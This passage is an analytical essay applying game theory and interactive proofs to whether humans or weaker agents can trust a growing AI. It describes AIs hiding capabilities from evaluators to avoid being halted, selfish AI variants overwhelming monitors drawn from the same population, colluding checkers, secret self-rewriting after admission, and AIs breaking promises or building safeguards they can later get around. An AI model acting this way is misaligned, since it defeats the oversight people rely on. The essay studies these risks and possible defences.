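Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, finds that a slow but persistent shift in power can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. The model allows the shift to play out over any number of periods, whereas Powell's condition compares one period with the next.

For example, suppose war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the discount factor is 0.95, and the rising side's chance of victory climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 in five steps of 0.1. No single step satisfies Powell's condition. But over five periods the discounted gain is (0.95⁵ × 0.8 − 0.3) × 0.8, or about 0.26, which exceeds the 0.2 that war destroys. The declining side does better by fighting at the start, even if its rival would give it everything during those five periods. A weaker agent should therefore estimate how strong the entrant will eventually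 become, as well as how much stronger it will be next month.

The entrant could also offer to limit its own growth. Fearon noted that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved a theorem based on this idea, using a model in which two states bargain over both territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide those resources freely, war never occurs, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state gives up enough capability now to make its promise about the future believable.

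Some states have limited their own military power. Chadefaux describes how the French minister Choiseul kept his navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's in the eighteenth century to avoid provoking a British attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships it had built or was building, which eased tension with Britain and Japan. Such restraint is probably more common than the historical record shows, because a state that expects its growth to alarm others may quietly choose not to grow.

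The theorem assumes that the rising side can hand over or destroy the sources of its power, which is doubtful for AI systems. An agent can give up machines and permissions but cannot easily give up knowledge. Chadefaux makes the same point about military training and experience, though he argues that such assets matter mainly in combination with material ones. If so, limiting computing power might still work. Some capabilities also come all at once, like a state's first nuclear weapon, so the rising side can offer only too much or too little.

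Bargaining over power becomes harder when the benefits of growth are also a source of power. In Chadefaux's example, China might not slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. War then becomes possible if the rising side values the future less than the declining side does. A declining state that cares about the future wants large concessions now, to preserve its later strength, and an impatient rival will not make them. A newcomer to the computing cluster would be an impatient rival if its operator planned to replace it within months.

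### Human leverage over AI

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies bargaining theory to the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. In its model, humans are the weaker party and AI systems are the growing one. There is no outside raider, so the model covers what AI leaves to humans but not how AI might defend them.

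Humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI (their no-interaction baseline). AI lets humans produce more from the same resources, so x_h is less than 1. In Mohseni's main illustration, it is one third.

Humans have two sources of leverage. One is the AI's dependence on human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If it can produce only a fraction θ of its full output without them, its dependence is 1 − θ. The other is the cost γ that humans can impose if bargaining fails, measured as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them better off than before only if

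x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose x_h is one third. An AI that would lose 40 percent of its output without humans could give them up to 40 percent of the resources, which is more than one third, and still be better off than without them. If it would lose only 20 percent, humans would also need to be able to impose a loss of more than 13 percent of its potential output. In that case the AI might prefer a peaceful settlement to a fight, but it would be even better off if humans did not exist.

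As an AI grows more capable, humans' threat of conflict weakens. Damage worth 100 is a tenth of the output of an AI that can produce 1,000, but only a hundredth for one that can produce 10,000. Greater capability does not by itself reduce the leverage humans get from the AI's dependence on them, because it multiplies what the AI can produce with and without them equally. But Mohseni assumes that dependence falls as capability grows, for instance once robots can run the supply chain for computing. This is plausible, but the model does not prove it, and Mohseni accepts that dependence might never end if new tasks for humans keep appearing.

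The weaker agent's leverage makes a good bargain possible but doesn't guarantee it. An AI with enough bargaining power can give humans only what keeps them working, or what they would get if talks broke down, whichever is more. Mohseni traced one path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all increase, along with the harm that conflict would do to humans. Humans fell below their baseline 27 percent of the way along it, although the AI depended on them enough to make a good bargain possible until 63 percent.

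A wider numerical check used 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. The AI depended on humans enough in 62 percent of them, but an uncaring AI left humans better off in only 37 percent. These figures show how much bargaining power matters in the model. They are not estimates of what will happen, because they depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose.

The leverage must also belong to someone the AI cannot easily replace. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In one computed example, an elite making up 5 percent of the population controls the AI's essential inputs, such as computing. The elite stays above its baseline until the AI is 92 percent independent, even if the AI does not care about the elite at all. Mohseni gave the rest of the population less bargaining power and higher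 losses from conflict. To stay above its own baseline, that group needs the AI to care about it a great deal long before the AI is 92 percent independent.

Competition among AIs helps the humans, as competition among protectors did in Thompson's model. It can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ, so this benefit disappears as the AIs stop needing humans. Mohseni answers the argument from comparative advantage in the same way, saying that humans may always have something to add, but that contribution must be worth more than the resources they need.

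Once both kinds of leverage are gone, humans must rely on the AI's alignment, which in this model means the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to human welfare rather than its own goal. If an AI fully independent of humans could produce 100 units with all the resources, this weight would have to be above about 0.98, and at 1,000 units above 0.998. These numbers depend on the units Mohseni uses for the two payoffs, but in any units the required weight approaches 1 if the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing with its capability. The required weight would be much lower for an AI whose goal could be satisfied.

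### Objections to Mohseni's argument

Some very unequal partners in nature, such as cells and their mitochondria, have stayed together for a very long time. Mohseni replies to these apparent counterexamples that such partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion when it acquired another way to do the same job. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. A stronger partner that controls the weaker one's reproduction can keep it alive, but humans would then be in the position of livestock, as in the case of Thompson's rational slave-owner.

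Another objection is that AI could make the world so rich that supporting humans would take almost none of its resources. Mohseni agrees that this would reduce the alignment required, but argues that an AI that neither needs nor cares about humans would still have less for its own uses if it left them any resources. The outcome depends on whether human needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. Humans cannot reduce their need for land, food and energy indefinitely, so the objection is strongest if the AI's goals are limited.

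A third possibility is that an AI with no need for humans would leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that humans would then keep their baseline. This limits the conclusion considerably, because the end of mutual benefit leads to loss for humans only if the AI also wants what they have. The AI could take this without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

Laws and institutions might also protect humans, as Salib and Goldstein propose. But their scheme works only while the AI gains from trade. Mohseni points out that once those gains end, the laws would need an enforcer to remain in force. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If the law were a constraint built into the AI itself, it would be a form of alignment.

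### Stopping growth, and hiding it

In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can also halt the AI's transition to a more capable and independent form after the first period and keep the terms they already have. If they let the transition continue, the two sides bargain again with the AI in a stronger position. Humans halt it whenever they expect the new terms to be worse for them, even if some other division of the larger output would have left both sides better off. If the AI could commit in advance to a division of the later output, these wasteful halts would never occur.

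In Mohseni's worked example, an AI becomes 50 times more capable between the first period and the second. Mohseni varied how independent the AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. When the AI gave no weight to human welfare, humans halted it wastefully in 65 percent of the combinations. Surprisingly, the share rose to 86 percent at a weight of 0.8, before falling to 43 percent at 0.99 and zero at 0.998. A moderately caring AI treats humans so well in the first period that they have more to lose by letting it grow. Some good will can therefore make a bargain harder to extend if it is too weak to protect humans after the AI grows.

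A threat to halt capable AIs also gives them a reason to hide what they can do. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to an AI, hiding its ability reduces its payoff by 3, and evaluators catch concealment 60 percent of the time. Hiding then gains the AI 4 on average, which is more than the 3 it loses. Mohseni shows that, if highly capable AIs are not too common, all of them will then hide, including those that care about humans. Concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions, and a low evaluation score is not enough to decide whether to halt an AI. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision on capability alone. Language models can already perform below their ability on tests when someone trains or instructs them to, but this doesn't show whether they would do so to avoid being halted.

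Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power, leaving out much stronger systems as he does in his work with Salib. He gives three reasons to expect a power shift: AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may improve themselves. He considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts, because they leave no time for the small adjustments that can keep the peace. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies or reach an accommodation.

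The evidence for sudden jumps comes from test scores, and Goldstein himself says there is no obvious way to convert a score into a chance of winning a conflict. A model might suddenly master arithmetic without becoming any more dangerous. But this uncertainty does not make peace more likely, because if humans and AIs disagree about who would win, each side may expect to do better by fighting.

Goldstein adds that some of the most obvious compromises would themselves shift power. If humans let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker. Each side would give up some of the strength it needs to hold the other to the deal. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, the kind of agreement Chadefaux describes.

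### How the guarantee can fail

An entrant's growth, or a rival's, can defeat a protection bargain in several ways. Some of them require no change in the entrant's intentions.

| Failure | What changes | What the weaker agent keeps per period in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence ends | The entrant no longer needs what the weaker agent supplies | 2 |
| Resistance loses force | Attacking costs the entrant less and less | 2 |
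| Terms are reopened | The entrant demands a higher fee and can back the demand with force | As little as 2 |
| The promiser is retrained or replaced | Its successor does not feel bound by the promise | 2, if the successor is hostile |
| The protector is overtaken | A raider becomes stronger than the entrant | 4.5 |
| The weaker agent refuses or strikes early | It expects one of the other failures | 6 if it refuses, less if it has to fight |

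The risk of replacement can make a bargain not worth accepting even when the newcomer is honest. Suppose the newcomer on the cluster would always keep its word, but its operator has a 15 percent chance each period of replacing it with a version that seizes everything. With a discount factor of 0.85, accepting is worth about 36.8 to the older agent, less than the 40 it gets by refusing. It should accept only if the chance of a hostile replacement is below about 11 percent per period.

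Mohseni's model of competing AI variants gives a reason to expect such replacements. Caring variants, which leave resources to humans, grow more slowly than selfish variants, which keep everything, so the selfish ones spread unless someone penalises them. If caring variants give up a third of their resources, penalties must take at least a third of the selfish variants' resources on average to stop them spreading. Monitors that catch 90 percent of selfish variants and confiscate half of what they have would be enough, since the average penalty would be 45 percent. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as selfish variants spread, and the selfish variants take over once they make up more than about 26 percent of the population.

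The same disadvantage can weaken a protector relative to its rivals. Mohseni considers several AIs that care about humans to different degrees and grow faster the more resources they keep. If even one of them cares too little, the human share eventually falls to the baseline level or below, however generous the others are. The model covers gifts of resources rather than armed defence, but defence also uses resources that the protector's rivals can spend on growth. A weaker agent therefore has to consider both whether its protector is honest and whether it will remain the strongest agent.

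If the weaker agent refuses the entrant and the entrant keeps growing outside, the weaker agent may have to spend more and more to keep it out. Powell shows that a state may prefer one costly war to paying for deterrence forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting the war at the best available moment.

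Other states may also attack to stop a bargain they are not part of. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state builds a superintelligent AI, because rivals could not rely on that state's promises once it had one. A state that accepted such a system for protection could therefore be attacked before the system could protect it.

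## Can agents bind themselves by showing each other their code?

A weaker agent refuses a fast-growing entrant because it can foresee that the entrant will gain by breaking its word. If the entrant is a computer program, the weaker agent may be able to read its code and find out whether it will keep its word. Open-source game theory studies agents that can read each other's code. We assume for now that the agents can also understand the code, and that the code they are shown is the code that runs.

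### Programs that read each other

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

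Tennenholtz's example was a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate and each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the program defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game lasts one round and nobody enforces it.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect against a copy of itself that had one extra comment in its code, even though the comment doesn't change what the copy does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

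A program could instead simulate the other one to see what it will do. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever decides. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. If that probability is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. However, the program also cooperates 5 percent of the time with a program that always defects.

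### How two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues used proofs instead of simulations. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express facts about what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it.

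The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If the axioms prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

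1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the first will, so if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves step 3. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

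*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains step 4, which can look like a trick, with a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." Suppose the sentence did have a proof. The programs could combine it with the fact that the proof exists to prove that both will cooperate, which would make them cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what the sentence states, so this reasoning proves it, and both programs do cooperate.

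A real program can't search for a proof forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages.

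### Prudent, suspicious and lenient programs

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get a payoff of 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the higher payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

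The second proof needs a stronger set of axioms. To show that FairBot would defect against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof will fail. That failure depends on Peano arithmetic being free of contradictions. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself, so PrudentBot adds it as an extra axiom.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against the unconditional cooperator by comparing that cooperator to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker. In a protection bargain, however, the unconditional cooperator is a weaker agent that admits everyone. A prudent entrant would protect agents that would have refused a treacherous entrant, and rob the rest. A weaker agent that wants protection from a prudent entrant must therefore let it see that it would refuse a treacherous one.

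Critch and colleagues compared two programs. The suspicious program, which is FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. The lenient program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If the limits are high enough, two suspicious programs cooperate with each other and two lenient ones defect. This follows from Löb's theorem, which implies that each suspicious program can prove that the other will cooperate, and each lenient program can prove that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95 percent wrongly guessed that two suspicious programs would defect.

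When a suspicious program meets a lenient one, the suspicious one defects and the lenient one cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured this, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their own proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

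Even specialists can misread a few lines of such code. Critch and colleagues also considered a program meant to pre-empt exploitation, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". As an easy exercise, they asked how it would behave against an unconditional cooperator, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues refuted this. Since the cooperator never defects, the condition can be true only if the first program defects. The first program is therefore searching for a proof of its own defection. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so it defects against a harmless partner.

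Critch and colleagues suggest that companies and other institutions could use the same logic. After inspecting each other's policies, staff and culture, two institutions could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not force either to cooperate, but it would be true if each had a settled practice of cooperating once it knew that the other would. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious about applying their theorems to governments and corporations. A constitution leaves far more to officials' judgement than a program leaves to the computer running it, so the case for binding by code is strongest when the entrant is an AI system.

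### The protection bargain as two programs

With restraint unconditional and defence dependent on admission and payment, the two agents might look like this in pseudocode:

```
ENTRANT
    never harm the weaker agent
    in each period when it admits me and pays the fee:
        keep raiders out

WEAKER AGENT
    if I can prove from the entrant's code that it will
    follow these rules in every later period:
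        admit it and pay the fee each period
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

If the proof is sound, the guarantee holds with probability 1. An entrant whose code would let it seize everything cannot get in, so a designer has to choose between an entrant that earns 1 per period and one that earns nothing. The bargain with the growing entrant failed because the entrant could not commit itself to keeping it, and such a proof would make that commitment possible.

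Only the weaker agent has to read the other's code, and it may well be the worse reader of the two. The entrant acts last, after seeing whether the weaker agent has admitted it and paid, so it does not need to prove anything about the weaker agent's code. This also removes the circularity that made Löb's theorem necessary for the two FairBots. If the entrant also had to act on trust, for instance by building defences before the first fee arrived, it would need a proof too, and the circularity would return.

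If the weaker agent finds no proof either way, the rule above tells it to refuse, so it may turn away an honest entrant whose code is too tangled to analyse. In the running example, that mistake lowers its payoff by 2.5 per period. A more lenient rule would admit any entrant unless there is proof that it will betray. Critch and colleagues show that a lenient program that considers only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. An entrant could get past any lenient rule by making its code complicated enough, whereas the strict rule gives honest entrants a reason to keep their code simple.

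### Self-modification and successors

A finite proof can cover an endless series of periods. The weaker agent has to prove that the entrant keeps the guarantee in the first period, and that if it keeps the guarantee in any period, it also keeps it in the next. But the second part assumes that the same program is still running. If the entrant can rewrite itself, the proof must also show that it will accept a new version only if that version keeps the guarantee and is equally strict about its own successors. The proof must show the same for any copies the entrant makes and any agents to which it hands over its permissions.

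Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about a player who can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. In any equilibrium without randomisation, such a player does whatever is best for it given the other's action. If both players can do this, the only possible outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Their model covers hidden differences between programs at the start, but an update that the weaker agent cannot see has the same effect, so a newcomer that can secretly replace its code after admission is bound only by its self-interest.

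Löb's theorem, which helps the FairBots, makes it harder for an entrant to vouch for its successors. The entrant cannot predict each action of a successor cleverer than itself, so it would like to approve the successor on general grounds, namely that the successor acts only on what it can prove to be safe. If both use the same axioms, the entrant must then prove that whatever those axioms prove is true. But by Löb's theorem, axioms that proved this about every statement would also prove every statement, including the false ones. The entrant could use stronger axioms than its successor, as PrudentBot does for its second check, but each generation would then need weaker axioms than the one before. Approving only successors that keep a few simple rules, such as never touching the older agent's credentials, avoids the problem but limits how much successors can change.

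The entrant's code also cannot stop its operator from replacing it. For the newcomer on the computing cluster, the proof would have to cover both the code and whatever system controls updates to it.

### Secrets, threats and unequal terms

Showing code can reveal secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. The second country's army may be strong or weak, and it has a vulnerable spot in one of two places. The first country would gain by attacking the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it does not attack while it has to guess. If the second country let inspectors in to prove its strength, they would also find the vulnerable spot. It may therefore keep them out even if its army is strong. The first country, believing that army is probably weak, then offers too little, and the two go to war.

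DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only to agents whose programs commit them to using it in an agreed way. In the bargain above, the weaker agent can keep its code private, because the entrant does not need to read it. The entrant has more reason to keep its code private, since raiders may learn from it how to get past the entrant's defences. It could limit disclosure to agents that provably will not pass the code on.

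They also prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. With these commitments, agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each agent at least as much as it could get if the others punished it as harshly as possible. These equilibria include both fair bargains and very unfair ones.

In the running example, suppose attacking a weaker agent that refuses to pay would leave the entrant worse off. If the agents couldn't read each other's code, the weaker agent could ignore a threat to attack. But the entrant could show it a program that protects anyone who pays 6.5 per period and attacks anyone who refuses. Since the program would attack even at a loss, the threat is credible. The weaker agent keeps 3.5 by paying and only 3 by refusing, so it pays.

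The weaker agent could also commit itself by showing a program that refuses any fee above 1, whatever the threat. The entrant's best reply is then to charge 1 and net 0.5. Both outcomes are program equilibria, and so is every fee between 0.5 and 7. If both agents show programs that refuse to compromise, the entrant attacks at a loss and the weaker agent is left with 3. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot offer no way to settle this kind of bargaining problem.

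An agent can also threaten to withhold help. In an example from *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024), a player who can commit in advance threatens to withhold information from a partner who does not comply, even though sharing it at that point would benefit both. A stronger newcomer could threaten to stop warning the weaker agent of raids.

Even among equals, programs can settle on quite different outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues worked out all the equilibria among eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma that gave each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The equilibria fell into three groups, in which each player got 2, 1.5 or 0. When the researchers simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation. But cooperation in this game divides the gains equally, so the result does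 not show which fee two unequal agents would settle on.

Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems that people use to check one another might collude. The same danger exists in a protection bargain. If the newcomer and the raider can read each other's code, they can credibly agree to share what the raider takes. The weaker agent's proof must therefore rule out side deals as well as direct attacks.

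### When agents learn or write their programs

Most present AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on numbers set by training, so they have no short program to read. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts the theory to such agents. Each player in the model has one adjustable number, or parameter, and the higher it is, the more likely the player is to cooperate. A player also responds to the other's parameter, and γ measures how strongly it does so relative to its response to its own. If γ is zero, neither player can see the other's parameter. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter to raise its own payoff.

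They used a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 to a lone defector and 0 to its victim. Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time. A small increase in a player's own chance of cooperating costs it 1.5 times that increase, while the same increase in the other's chance gains it 3.5 times as much. Raising its own parameter by a little also raises the other's cooperation, by γ times as much as its own. Becoming more cooperative therefore pays when 3.5γ is more than 1.5, that is, when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. In general, the threshold is

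γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for being the victim. In a harsher version of the game, with T at 6 and P at 2, the threshold rises to 5/7.

Todorov and colleagues tested the formula with 100 values of γ between 0 and 1.5, running 20 random starts for each. Learning switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted values of γ. But the formula describes only the initial direction of learning. At γ = 0.7, well above the threshold for the standard game, full cooperation was not an equilibrium because either player could gain about 1 by deviating, though it was an equilibrium at γ = 1.5. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other, starting from no response, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

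The players in this model are equals, but the calculation suggests that a stronger entrant learns to behave well when the weaker agent responds strongly to what it sees inside the entrant. If the weaker agent cannot reverse its decision to admit the entrant, it can respond only before admitting it. It can therefore influence what kind of entrant arrives, but not what the entrant learns to do later.

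Language models can also read and write ordinary programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models predict what a program will do, using 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to say whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

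The researchers then had agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents often wrote misleading code, but they did not do much better than their opponents. Agents of all three kinds generally did best against the cooperative ones, which were exploited only moderately.

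Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used these payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a large population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. Readable code therefore did not guarantee that honest agents would win. The players could also rewrite their programs every round, so no program bound its author for more than one round.

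None of these agents proved anything about the code it read. Language models can now write such proofs, at least for small programs. The results of Duclaux and colleagues concern programs only a few lines long, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code behind those results.

A weaker agent that can predict whether an entrant is honest, but can't prove it, must also consider how common honest entrants are. Suppose its predictions are right 88 percent of the time, for honest and treacherous entrants alike. If half of all entrants are honest, one that it predicts is honest has an 88 percent chance of being so, above the 62 percent that the weaker agent needs in the running example. If only one in ten is honest, the chance falls to about 45 percent, and the weaker agent should refuse even the entrants it predicts are honest. Admitting them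 makes sense only if at least 18 percent of all entrants are honest.

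## Can a weaker agent check what a stronger one will do?

Reading a newcomer's code helps only if the weaker agent can understand it, and a much more capable newcomer may know which mistakes the weaker agent will make. Even so, the weaker agent may be able to check some of what the newcomer tells it.

### The case against

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the strongest case that a weaker agent's checks would fail. In its scenario, humanity is the weaker agent but can still shut down a young AI that doesn't care about humans. The AI offers a deal: if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, it will spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would find wonderful.

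Yudkowsky and Soares expect the grown AI to break the deal, because nobody could then punish it and training is unlikely to have given it anything like human honour. But they argue that the deal would fail even if the AI could bind itself. Suppose a reckless developer is two months away from building a second AI that would destroy both humanity and the first one, so both sides badly want a deal. The humans still cannot tell whether the AI has really committed itself, is lying, or has misjudged what it will want later.

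They compare the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. If salesmen offered cars at random, it would make sense to buy whenever at least 80 percent of cars worked. But a clever salesman can tell which buyers know about cars, and may sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. An ignorant buyer then can't rely on the overall share of working cars. Similarly, an entrant's good record with other agents means little if those agents were better at spotting cheats than the humans are.

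By the rule in the running example, people whom the second AI would otherwise kill should accept even a very doubtful promise, because they would be no better off refusing than being betrayed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a car buyer's lack of other options does not make the car work. Desperation can even make matters worse, because the AI has no practical reason to be honest with humans who would release any AI that asked, just as PrudentBot has no reason to cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone.

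The AI would also have to keep its promise after it became more capable. Most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence might regard its younger self's promises the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say this analogy should be treated with caution. But if it holds, a perfect lie detector would not be enough, because a young AI could sincerely promise something its later self would not do. Humans would have to work out how the later system would make decisions.

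Yudkowsky and Soares argue against accepting an AI's offer of tools for reading its mind or of help building safeguards. An AI that isn't very intelligent may be wrong about its own future behaviour, and a very intelligent one can probably fool the people who use its tools. An AI able to design robust safeguards could also design ones that it can get round later.

This argument is convincing for anything the humans would have to take on trust, such as a program that supposedly detects lies, but less so for claims they can check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number may take an enormous computer, but an ordinary one can multiply the factors to confirm the answer, so the humans don't have to trust the enormous computer.

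### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have studied this kind of checking since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier tests the claim by asking questions it chooses partly at random.

Suppose the newcomer on the computing cluster has maps of two networks that raiders use, each with 20 unnamed machines. It claims that they are different networks, not one network drawn in two ways. The older agent can't test this by trying every way of matching the machines, since there are more than two billion billion. Instead, it does the following:

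1. It secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two maps.
2. It redraws that map with the machines in random positions.
3. It shows the newcomer the new drawing and asks which map it came from.

If the networks are different, a newcomer that is good enough at comparing maps answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the drawing could have come from either map, so any newcomer can only guess, however capable it is. A false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten rounds. The older agent never has to compare the maps, but it must keep its coin flips secret, which may be hard on a cluster where the newcomer has wide permissions.

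*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the two conditions that define an interactive proof. An honest prover must be very likely to convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness), and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one (soundness). Soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest, so the method suits a newcomer that the weaker agent distrusts. A fast verifier can use it to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it took far longer than the verifier could run.

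That result covers problems with a precise mathematical definition. AI systems often do work that depends on outside sources, such as a human expert or the web. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why some work of this kind has no efficient proof. If one wrong answer from the source could change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer. The paper gives proofs for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong. Suppose the newcomer summarises a million log entries, and could reach a false conclusion only by misreporting at least 5 percent of them. Checking 60 random entries would expose a false summary about 95 percent of the time.

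The guarantee in a protection bargain is not robust in this sense, because a single action can break it. If an entrant behaves perfectly in 999,999 actions and seizes the machines in the next, spot checks would almost certainly miss that one action.

A weaker agent that runs the newcomer as a program on its own machine can save a copy of the program's state and return to it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) bases a type of proof on this. The verifier asks the prover a question, restores the earlier state and asks another, so the prover never learns about the other questions and cannot make its answers fit together. In one test, the verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to its outside source, while repeating the largest computation would have taken 67 million. The method fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the verifier does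 not reset. The weaker agent could therefore use it while the newcomer runs in a sealed test environment, but not once the newcomer has an account and network access.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculated how many checks a fallible person would need in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their example, an AI writes a conference schedule and claims it has no clashes. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a single clash passes 99 percent of the time. If the organiser does 90 percent of checks correctly and wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad schedule, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks in a row. Each check also gives an honest AI another chance to fail by accident.

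Several easy checks can still be more reliable than one hard check. In another of their examples, which uses assumed error rates, five quick random tests of a long multiplication let a wrong result through at most 3.3 percent of the time. Doing the whole multiplication once by hand could let one through up to 6.2 percent of the time.

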